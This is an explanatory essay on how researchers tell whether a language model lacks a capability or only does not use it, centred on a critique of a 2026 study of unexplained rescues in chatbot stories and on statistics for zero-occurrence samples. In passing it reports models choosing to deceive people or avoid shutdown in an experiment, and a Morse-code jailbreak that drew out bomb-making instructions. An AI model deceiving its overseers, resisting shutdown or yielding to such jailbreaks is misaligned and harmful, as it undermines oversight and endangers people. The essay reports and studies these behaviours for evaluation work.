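# Does a language model lack a capability or only not use it? Direct requests as a follow-up check

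## Behaviour, capability and the two-step test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Researchers who collect a model's answers sometimes notice that they never contain a certain kind of content. The model may be unable to produce that content, or it may be able to and write other things instead. A common way to find out is to ask for the content directly and see whether the model produces it. This check is quick and easy, and researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from it.

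For example, Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 openly downloadable models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Only models from Google's Gemma family used the words "initially", "remarkably" or "relatively"; the other 13 models used none of them in roughly 900,000 poems. Matthews and Hamilton did not then ask those 13 models to use the words, but anyone who has used such a chatbot would expect it to have no trouble writing a sonnet containing "relatively" if asked.

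The check has two steps. The researcher first samples default generation (some papers say "standard generation"), which is what a model writes when the prompt neither asks for nor mentions the content under study. The researcher counts how often the content appears, then sends an extraction prompt, which asks outright for the content the model did not produce by default. If the count is zero and the request succeeds, researchers usually conclude that inability did not cause the absence.

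A model's default behaviour often reflects a strong habit rather than a missing capability. Language models that write fiction keep calling their characters Elara and Elias, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured this habit in 44,782 stories by 20 models. By default, two random characters from a model's stories had on average a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. The researchers then had each model write the story with blanks for the names and propose several sets of names to fill them. That step alone cut the figure by 89%, and adding a counter that steered the choice away from overused names brought it down to 0.4%, so the models could produce many other names. The results depended a good deal on how the researchers asked. A plain list of forbidden names worked much worse, because a few new names became common in the stories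 and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half.

### Why "never does" and "cannot do" concern different prompts

A model does not keep finished answers in store. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence, and the model computes new scores for the next draw. This goes on until the answer ends. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

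P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt x stands to the right of the bar in every factor, so a change of prompt can change all of them. To get the probability that an answer contains some content, one adds up the probabilities of all the answers that contain it. The two-step check estimates two such sums:

P(content | ordinary prompt) and P(content | extraction prompt)

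A model's probability of writing something under an ordinary prompt need not be mathematically close to its probability under a prompt that asks for it directly. For example, a model might give the word "relatively" a probability of one in ten million when asked for a haiku about winter, and nine in ten when also asked to include that word. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. The claim that a model never writes something is about its probability under ordinary prompts, while the claim that it cannot write it covers every prompt anyone might try, including extraction prompts, so one success is enough to put the second claim in doubt.

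"Cannot" is almost never literally true of a language model. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing. A useful notion of capability therefore needs a threshold. For test questions, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats a question as within a model's reach if a single attempt succeeds with a probability above some small value, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 63% over a thousand attempts. This threshold works well when the prompt is fixed and already asks for the thing being tested. In the case of the poems, however, it would put the word "relatively" out of reach for 13 models, because it doesn't account for trying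 a different prompt.

### Capability and propensity

Capability here means what a model can do under some suitable prompt or setting. Propensity means what a model tends to do, and how often, in a given range of situations. This use of "capability" matches common practice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes such evaluations as concerned with what AI systems can and cannot do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, including biases and stylistic preferences.

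Their example is a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. Its assignments are poor, which would look like a lack of skill in a test that scored only the results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing measurements of tendencies often mix tendency with capability in this way when the test situations differ in difficulty. They also point out that more of a capability helps with a task, while a tendency such as caution can hurt by being too weak or too strong, and they build a mathematical model on this difference.

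*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety assessments into four kinds, according to whether they target capabilities or propensities and whether they look at behaviour or at a model's internals. Both steps of the two-step check look at behaviour, but the first, counting default generations, is a small measurement of propensity, while the second, sending an extraction prompt, is a small measurement of capability. Elicitation is the general term for bringing out what a model can do, by prompting or by further training.

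Which of the two numbers matters depends on the worry. If the worry is that someone will deliberately ask a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon, the relevant quantity is P(content | extraction prompt), and a clean record in ordinary conversation is not reassuring. If the worry is that a model will deceive its users unprompted, the default rate matters more, though a small tendency to deceive is more dangerous in a highly capable model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) asks evaluators to elicit dangerous capabilities and to separately assess the system's tendency to use them.

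### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a similar problem with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it in concrete situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, partly because of limited memory and wandering attention, so a linguist has to infer the speaker's grammar from it indirectly.

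The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using examples from developmental and animal psychology that closely resemble the two-step check. Infants drop their toys with no apparent thought for gravity, which might suggest they do not know that unsupported objects fall. Experimenters removed the need for motor control by showing infants a puppet show in which some objects floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at those objects, so they had the knowledge but had not shown it in how they handled their toys. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never talk, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with American Sign Language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because the failure remained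 after the obstacle was removed, it became safer to conclude that the competence was missing.

Some obstacles to performance are specific to language models. The word "strawberry" may reach a model as three tokens, in which case, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues, failing a question about its letters is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Such a model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format and still assign the higher probability to the right completion. The same work warns against concluding from a single success or failure that a model has or lacks a capacity.

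How far the analogy holds is debatable. People find sentences harder to understand as more clauses are nested inside one another, and linguists attribute this to the limits of working memory, which they consider separate from grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current language models, taken as theories of human language, offer no good explanation of this pattern. A single trained network produces all of a model's output, and it is not obvious which parts of the network would hold the knowledge and which would hinder its use.

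There is also a simpler mismatch. Infants drop toys because of poor motor control, and a model miscounts letters because it processes text as tokens, but no comparable obstacle kept the 13 models from writing "relatively". They were writing poems that used other words, not trying to write "relatively" and failing.

### The conditional analysis of capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that allows for this. They start from the definition they believe most practitioners already use: a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions (a wording of the prompt, a sampling method and so on) in which it reliably does X. They show why "reliably" is needed with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any sonnet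 ever written, but it would be silly to say it can write sonnets.

They think this definition is still too broad. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57. This answer is correct, and will be every time the user repeats the exchange, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

So Harding and Sharadin add a condition, borrowed from an old idea in philosophy that a person is able to do whatever they would do if they tried. On their version, a model is able to do X if there are background conditions in which, reliably across test cases, its output succeeds at X whenever doing X is the aim that best explains that output. As shorthand they say that the model "tries" to do X, without claiming that it has a will or intentions. They also give a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when a relevant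 part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. If the question is "what is 23 + 34", a model that is really adding will change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". The model instructed to output 57 fails the test because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24.

An evaluator who follows this analysis runs many test cases under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs in which the model was not trying to do X, and measures the success rate among the rest. If that rate is high under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability. Harding and Sharadin add that the result is less trustworthy when few outputs remain.

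For a model that succeeds only when asked, the consequence is straightforward. It has the capability, provided that the success holds up over many requests and is not of the "output 57" kind. The default generations do not count against it, however many there are, because the evaluator discards them: in those poems the model was not trying to write "relatively". One can put the point as a product, leaving aside content that appears by accident:

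P(content | prompt) = P(tries | prompt) × P(succeeds | tries, prompt)

Under an ordinary prompt, the first factor, how often the model tries, is close to zero, so the count is almost no evidence about the second, its ability to succeed. An extraction prompt makes the model try more often, so its ability can be measured. Harding and Sharadin use the same split to describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that adjusts a model towards answers human raters prefer. In their view, it mostly lowers how often a model tries to produce outputs such as hate speech and leaves the ability to produce them in place. They note that evaluators who care about what a model will actually do should also measure and report its propensity to try.

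The analysis has a weakness, which its proponents concede. Training might be so thorough that no prompt gets the model to try. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would want to say that the ability had gone. They suggest also requiring that some route to the behaviour be practically available, which for a text model depends on how much probability it gives to outputs that count as the behaviour. A prompt that successfully extracts content removes this worry for that content, because it demonstrates such a route.

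Some users may be unable to draw out a model's ability with an extraction prompt. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. For example, some customer-service tools let people choose only from a fixed menu of questions. If nothing on the menu works as an extraction prompt, the model has the general ability but lacks the deployment-specific one.

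Other definitions of capability would lead to different conclusions from the same facts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that always defines a capability over a stated set of inputs. A model could then have the capability for direct requests and lack it for ordinary prompts, and there would be no further question about whether it "really" has it. Under another definition, a model has a capability if some circuit inside it can do the computation, even if that circuit is never active. A successful request would then be indirect evidence at best. The conditional analysis fits the two-step check better than either definition because it explains why the second step is needed.

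### Four conclusions people draw

When the count is zero and the request succeeds, researchers write up the result in at least four ways. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, a study of chatbots that left unexplained rescues out of their stories and advice, words its findings in all four. From weakest to strongest they are:

1. The model can produce the content on request. This concerns P(content | extraction prompt) and nothing else. A modest number of successful requests supports it, if the researcher varies the wording and makes sure that the prompt did not hand the model its answer.

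2. The model learned the content in training. A successful request fits this, but the model might also have put the content together on the spot from general skill, or taken it from the request. To tell these apart a researcher needs a matched control, a comparison item chosen and tested in the same way that the model cannot have learned. For a common English adverb that would be pedantry. For a passage from a particular novel it is the whole question.

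3. Something suppresses the content by default. This is a claim about a cause, and a low default rate is poor evidence for it. Poets have little use for "relatively", and a model that imitates poets would leave the word out with nothing holding it back. The researcher has to vary the suspected cause, for instance by comparing the same model before and after a stage of training, and see whether the default rate moves.

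4. The content will stay absent in ordinary use. This is a forecast about P(content | ordinary prompt) across all the prompts that users will send, and the extraction prompt contributes nothing to it. It calls for a large sample of default generations from prompts that resemble real use, and real use has a way of going beyond what testers thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release.

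The four conclusions are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a stronger one does not always imply a weaker one. A model that could not produce the content under any prompt would not produce it in ordinary use either, so the forecast can be true when the claim about ability is false. The forecast can also be false when the other three conclusions are true, if next week's users send a prompt that removes whatever was holding the content back. A model can only suppress content it is able to produce, but being able to produce it is not evidence of suppression.

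## A worked case: stories and advice without unexplained rescues

Shigemura's study, published in February 2026, applies the two-step check to a type of plot event rather than a word. In some stories a problem goes away without explanation, as when a god steps in or a stranger turns up with exactly the money the hero owes. Shigemura calls such solutions "non-causal solution frames", a term that covers divine intervention, unexplained coincidence and similar solutions with no mechanism that a reader could follow or copy. Critics call the theatrical version deus ex machina. Myths, fairy tales and saints' lives contain many such rescues, so chatbots' training text surely does too.

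Shigemura gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios, each in two contexts. In the narrative context the model wrote a story, and in the problem-solving context it gave practical advice. He ran every combination five times, which produced 50 stories and 50 pieces of advice from each model, or 300 answers in total. None of the prompts invited supernatural or unexplained help. He found no non-causal solution in any of the answers, and reports a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1.2%.

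He then wrote two extraction prompts that asked directly for examples of such solutions, and ran 30 trials on each model. The three models succeeded in 25, 26 and 24 trials, or 75 out of 90 in total.

Shigemura concludes that the models have learned this content and that "generation-time selection" keeps it out of their ordinary answers. He rejects what he calls the data-exhaustive assumption, that whatever is in the training data will also appear in the output. He argues that unexplained rescues are in the training data and that the models can reproduce them on request, yet none appeared in 300 answers. The presence of content in training therefore does not predict its appearance in output. He attributes the absence of rescues to "task-conditioned generation policies" shaped by alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, and writes that these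 policies can "comprehensively suppress" learned content.

### What counted as an unexplained rescue

The result of zero depends on a narrow definition. Shigemura acknowledges this and gives examples of reasoning that a wider definition might include, such as explaining events by their purpose or giving human motives to things. His definition also covers only how a problem gets solved, so a story can be full of magic and still not count.

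Default stories do contain magic. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." The example they print, by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is about a keeper who tends a captured nebula in a lighthouse that signals to the stars. The nebula is part of the setting, and it would become a non-causal solution only if it got someone out of trouble without the story ever explaining how.

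*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, covers a related question about endings. The researchers derived a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories and had five models write stories from the same prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about each of the 61,608 human and model stories, including whether the protagonist's choices or external events drove the resolution. The protagonist's choices did so in 69% of the models' stories and 46% of the human ones. The models' plots also scored higher for an unbroken chain of causes, 4.20 against 3.92 on a five-point scale.

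These figures make Shigemura's result more believable, since they show that models tend to write tidy endings with clear causes. In the remaining 31% of the models' stories, external events at least partly drove the resolution. Most of these events are probably explained (the police arrive because a neighbour called them), but an annotator might have trouble deciding whether each explanation is good enough.

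In his study, Shigemura made all of these decisions himself and counted ambiguous cases as absent. This biases the count towards the paper's finding, which is an absence, though the same rule would be cautious in many other studies. The cautious approach here would have been to count every ambiguous case as present and show that the total was still close to zero.

Shigemura concedes that he did not check his judgements against a second reader's. Some disagreement would have been normal. When Russell and colleagues had two people answer 240 of their questions about 12 stories, the two gave the same answer 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74. Those questions covered many features and often had several possible answers, so the 23% disagreement rate does not carry over to a yes-or-no judgement about miracles.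 But a claim of exactly zero is fragile, because reclassifying three answers would turn 0% into 1%.

A second annotator alone would not have been enough. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the expected agreement. If both readers mark all 300 answers "absent", observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero. Perfect agreement also would not show that the readers can spot unexplained rescues, because two readers who overlook them would agree too. A better test would mix in stories that do contain unexplained rescues and check whether a reader who does not know which they are can find them.

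There is also some doubt about exactly which systems produced the answers, because Shigemura used the models through their web interfaces, where a company can change the model or its hidden instructions without notice. He acknowledges that this makes the results harder to reproduce and recommends using programming interfaces and stating the version.

Researchers who use chatbots through the web can still keep good records, though. In November 2025, Raipola, Mäkelä and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale in *llm generated narrative responses to minimal story prompts*. They gave four chatbots the scenario "Someone makes a mistake" in three wordings, five times each. They used new accounts, or a new document for Microsoft's Copilot, and recorded a version or date for each system. They published all 60 texts, so anyone can reread them and disagree about what happens in them. Shigemura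 offers his prompts, annotation criteria and anonymised samples of the output on request.

### Listing examples and using them

The follow-up was supposed to show that the models could produce what they had left out. It set them a different task, however.

| | Main study | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Write a story or give advice | List examples of non-causal solutions |
| Role of the content | It had to solve the problem in the scenario | It had to appear as an example |
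| Number of answers | 300 | 90 |
| Answers with the content | 0 | 75 |

Two things changed between the columns. The prompt asked for the content, and the model no longer had to do anything with it. Part of the difference may therefore come from the change of task. We could attribute the difference to the request if the models had written 75 stories with unexplained rescues when asked.

Language models can be noticeably better at describing a concept than at using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Models that defined a concept correctly often failed to recognise it in a text, write an example of it or edit a text to fit it. This gap is less of a concern for Shigemura's trials, because listing examples is more demanding than giving a definition. But a listed example does not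 have to fit a plot that the model has been building for several paragraphs.

For stories, this is mostly a gap in the evidence, because hardly anyone would doubt that these three models can end a story with a miracle if asked. Advice, which made up half of the 300 answers, is less clear. If a user described a debt and asked for a plan in which the money simply appears, a model might comply, treat the request as a joke, or add a paragraph about debt counselling. Its ability to list famous miracles is very weak evidence of which it would do.

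A better follow-up would keep the ten scenarios and two contexts, add a sentence to each prompt asking for something unexplained to solve the problem, and score the answers by the same rule. This would be easy to run, and each default answer could be compared with an answer to a prompt that differed only in the added request.

The paper also does not explain why 15 of the 90 trials failed. If the models refused, the failures are evidence about their willingness. If they offered rescues that had ordinary causes, they may not have fully understood the category, which would weaken the claim that they know it well and leave it out. If the annotator set aside doubtful examples, as he did in the main study, the true success rate was higher than 75 in 90. Quoting a few of the failed answers would have helped readers distinguish between these explanations.

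In his limitations section, Shigemura calls these trials a "supplementary qualitative verification", which he ran after the main study without preregistering them. He says he did not design them to estimate frequencies or make formal comparisons, and he suggests probing the models' internals as another way to measure capability. The abstract uses the stronger phrase "verified reconstruction capability".

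The weakest of the four conclusions, that a model can produce the content on request, needs only a few clear successes. The study has 75, so the lack of a registered plan does little to undermine that conclusion. These successes suggest that the three models can usually list examples of unexplained rescues when asked. The study did not test whether the models can use such a rescue to resolve a given story or would offer one as advice.

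### Whether the models learned it in training

The title says that the models learned the content, which is the second conclusion. The trials are weak evidence for it, because the extraction prompts described the kind of content requested and a model could have made up an example from the description. There was also no matched control, and it is hard to think of one, because no kind of miracle is certain to be absent from training data that covers much of the internet.

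Shigemura cites two papers from January 2026 for support. His bibliography has a placeholder instead of their authors' names and gives both papers the wrong titles, so a reader has to identify them by their preprint numbers.

One of them is by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. They tested whether four commercial models from 2025 would reproduce published books. In their most successful runs they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their other attempts recovered at most 10% of a book.

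Their evidence that the models learned this text in training is very strong. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, which a model has practically no chance of composing by accident. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and the attempt failed at the first stage, as expected.

There is no such test for unexplained rescues. A model that writes "an angel appeared and paid the debt" may be recalling a particular legend or combining an angel with a debt, and the sentence looks the same either way. The book study therefore supports the general point that a model can hold training content that people seldom see, but it gives no method for showing that a model holds a type of plot. Ahmed and colleagues say they make no general claims about extracting books, let alone about other content. They noticed that the text they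 could not match to the books often reused the books' characters, themes and plot elements. This observation comes closest to Shigemura's subject, but they did not measure the reuse and warn against drawing strong conclusions from their examples.

Shigemura's abstract cites findings on "memorization contiguity". In the book study, contiguity is mainly part of the scoring. The researchers required long unbroken or nearly unbroken passages so that they could be sure of their claims. This doesn't show how models store content or what determines when they express it. The researchers also didn't measure how often the models quote these books in ordinary use, so their results don't compare default and requested output.

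One of their results does bear on how to interpret a follow-up trial. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but further attempts recovered more of the same books. They conclude that a model that refuses may still have memorised the text. Some of Shigemura's 15 failures might likewise have become successes with further attempts.

The second conclusion is still almost certainly true of Shigemura's three models, because stories of divine rescue are everywhere in the public record. Everybody knew this before the trials, and the 75 successes add little to that evidence.

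### Whether something selected against it

"Generation-time selection" is a version of the third conclusion, that something suppresses the content by default. Shigemura argues for it by refuting the data-exhaustive assumption, so it matters how strong that assumption is.

The assumption is plainly false if taken literally, because three hundred answers cannot contain everything in billions of training documents. A more plausible version is that the more common something is in the training data, the more common it is in the output. Testing that requires counting in both, and Shigemura counted only in the output. He could hardly have counted in the training data, because the makers of these three models do not publish it.

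The training count would also have to come from comparable texts. Even a perfect imitator of its training data, with no alignment training, would answer a request for advice as people do, and people rarely include miracles in advice on, say, fixing a boiler. The expected number is less obvious for stories. If one in a thousand comparable human stories ended in an unexplained rescue (an invented figure), the imitator would produce an average of 0.15 such endings in 150 stories, and zero would be by far the most likely count. Imitation alone therefore produces the dependence on context that Shigemura presents as the alternative to data-exhaustive generation.

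Hamilton and Mimno used OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, so they could count words in both the generated stories and the training data. Of their 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias". "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary English novels, 4.0 in the fiction among OLMo 3's pretraining documents, and 52.7 in the stories used in its post-training. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words.

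This is much better evidence that output does not mirror the frequencies in training data. It also shows that training data can still matter. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the first stage of post-training, where a model imitates example answers, 8.0% of those in the next stage, which trains on preferred answers, and 10.9% of those in the final stage of reinforcement learning. A small amount of data at the right stage may therefore have had a large effect.

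Hamilton and Mimno also describe a case closer to Shigemura's. The post-training stories included a good deal of fan fiction and some adult content, but OLMo 3 does not typically write inappropriate content in its stories. They suggest that alignment training may steer models towards the safest material, and leave the question to future work. They have far more data than Shigemura and are more careful about the cause.

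His other reference from January 2026 fits his argument badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI systems. They then put the models in the position of an AI assistant and had them choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When they added documents in which AI systems behave badly, which made up about 1% of the training text, the figure rose to 51%. When they instead added a similar quantity of documents about AI systems behaving well, it fell to 9%.

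So the content of the training data changed what the models chose, and by a large amount in the second case. Most of that gap remained after the later training that turned the models into assistants. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with the good examples chose it 9% of the time. A reader could cite this paper as evidence that training content predicts output.

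The paper does contain complications that Shigemura might have used. The documents about misbehaviour had no effect on a separate set of questions without matching documents. After assistant training, the model trained on them chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary text. So more of something in training does not always mean more of it in the output. But these results come from two-option questions, and the paper does not measure how often any kind of solution appears in stories or advice.

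The two papers also use "prior" differently. Shigemura's "alignment-induced discourse priors" are tendencies that alignment training produces. For Tice and colleagues, an alignment prior is the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a persona. It comes from the pretraining text, before any alignment training. Their experiment is not evidence that later training removed unexplained rescues from a chatbot's stories.

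Shigemura takes the absence of unexplained rescues from both stories and advice as a sign of one broad constraint, since one might expect such rescues in fiction. But they may be absent for different reasons. Telling someone to rely on a miracle is bad advice, and many writers would consider a miracle a weak ending to a story. He did not compare a model before and after alignment training or vary any other suspected cause, so his data cannot distinguish suppression from these simpler explanations, and the third conclusion remains a hypothesis.

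### Whether it will stay absent

The 300 answers give limited support to the fourth conclusion, a forecast about ordinary use. If the annotation is sound, they show that unexplained rescues are uncommon in these models' answers to these ten scenarios. The paper's claim that the models suppress learned content "across diverse contexts" goes further than that, because the answers cover only two contexts. Ordinary use also includes requests for fairy tales, parables and bedtime stories about guardian angels, even when the user doesn't say how the story should end.

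Shigemura acknowledges that prompts that explicitly allow supernatural elements, or try to provoke them, might change the result. He recommends repeating the study with such prompts, with more model families, and at different times.

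## What zero occurrences in a sample can show

Predicting that some content will stay absent requires knowing how low its default rate is, and a count of zero is consistent with a range of rates. Shigemura found no unexplained rescues in 300 answers. If each answer had a 0.5% chance of containing one, the chance of finding none in 300 would still be 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. At the same rate, a million answers would contain about 5,000 unexplained rescues.

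### The upper bound after a clean sample

Suppose that every answer contains the content with the same probability p, independently of the others. A sample of n answers then comes out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks as p grows, so at some value of p a clean sample has only a small probability α, such as 5%, and the researcher treats any higher rate as ruled out. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives the upper bound:

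p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln(α)/n, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. After n trials with no occurrences, the rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is popular in medicine, for example when a new treatment has caused no complications so far. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that zero events do not mean zero risk.

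Papers usually report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Setting α = 0.025 in the formula gives the upper end of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation instead. It includes every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. When the observed rate is zero, the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives the formula in the table.

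| Method | Upper bound after zero hits | n = 300 | n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of three | 3/n | 1.00% | 3.00% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 1.22% | 3.62% |
| Wilson | 3.84/(n + 3.84) | 1.26% | 3.70% |

Shigemura names the Wilson method but reports upper bounds from the exact method, 1.2% for the whole sample and 3.6% for each model's 100 answers. The Wilson bounds would round to 1.3% and 3.7%. The slip is harmless because a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point wouldn't change the conclusion.

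A sample with zero occurrences, however large, does not support the claim that p is exactly zero. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, recommends choosing a small rate ε and testing whether p is below it. At significance level α, this takes at least ln(α)/ln(1 − ε) answers with no occurrences. For α = 5%, that is 299 answers when ε = 1% and 2,995 when ε = 0.1%.

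The researcher has to fix the number of answers in advance. Someone who restarted the count after every hit would eventually get 300 answers in a row without a hit from any model with a rate below 100%. For researchers who want to check the data as they go and choose when to stop, Chang points to confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to remain valid whenever the sampling stops.

The upper limit on the rate is also higher when a researcher checks for many possible absences. Matthews and Hamilton's 13 models never wrote "relatively" in about 900,000 poems, so the rule of three puts the rate at no more than one poem in 300,000. That limit would be valid if they had picked the word beforehand. If they had checked 1,000 words to see which were missing, some would probably be missing by chance. Colombi and colleagues give a correction for M candidates, ln(M/α)/n. With M = 1,000, n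 = 900,000 and α = 0.05, it raises the limit to about one poem in 91,000. M has to include every word checked. They warn that counting only the words that turned out to be absent makes the limit too low.

### Five answers to the same prompt

All of these formulas assume independent answers. Shigemura's 300 answers came from running 60 combinations of prompt and model five times each. Five stories that one model writes from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the fifth adds less information than a story from a new prompt would.

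Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per combination, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike answers from the same combination are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different combinations, and 1 if they always agree on whether the content is there. If ρ = 0.5, the 300 answers count as 300/3 = 100 independent ones, and the exact upper bound rises from 1.2% to 3.6%. If ρ = 1, they count as 60, and the bound is about 6%.

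Nobody can estimate ρ from Shigemura's data, because all the answers got the same label. For rare content, though, ρ has a fairly simple meaning. If the content appears in half of the answers to a few susceptible prompts and never anywhere else, ρ is about 0.5. (The effective sample size is an approximation, which is a little pessimistic in this case. Working out the probability of 60 clean groups directly gives a bound of 3.1%.)

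There is good evidence that rare behaviour clusters like this. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. It sampled five answers to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
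| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no unsafe answer in the first 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with at least one in the next 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Qwen gave at least one unsafe answer in 150 attempts to 1,554 of the prompts, or 27%. If every prompt had the same 7.5% risk per attempt, nearly all of them would have failed at least once. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate across this many prompts, but they missed about half of the prompts that could fail. Some of the late failures may be judge errors, since the judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of a sample of 200 answers, and one wrong label in 150 is enough to make a prompt count as failing.

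Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found even tighter clusters of failures in school maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in word-problem templates to get about 100,000 versions of each. In one template, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. A tester who happened to leave out 2/7 would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability on that template.

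A researcher who can collect only 300 answers and wants to estimate the average rate across prompts should use 300 different prompts once each. Repeating a prompt helps estimate how likely the content is under that prompt.

### Forecasting from the most susceptible prompts

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what happens when a developer tests a model on a few hundred prompts and users then send it many thousands. Labelling each answer "yes" or "no" helps little if every label is "no". Elicitation probabilities carry more information, because two prompts that have so far produced only answers without the behaviour may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

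The largest of these probabilities often account for most of the risk. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 999 have an elicitation probability of one in a million and one has a probability of one in ten. If the model answers each prompt once, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀₀₀)

which comes to about 10.1%, nearly all of it from one prompt. A larger set of prompts will usually contain more extreme ones, so the forecaster needs to know how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate this as follows:

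1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points. The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores.
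5. For a deployment with n prompts, set S = 1/n and read off the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
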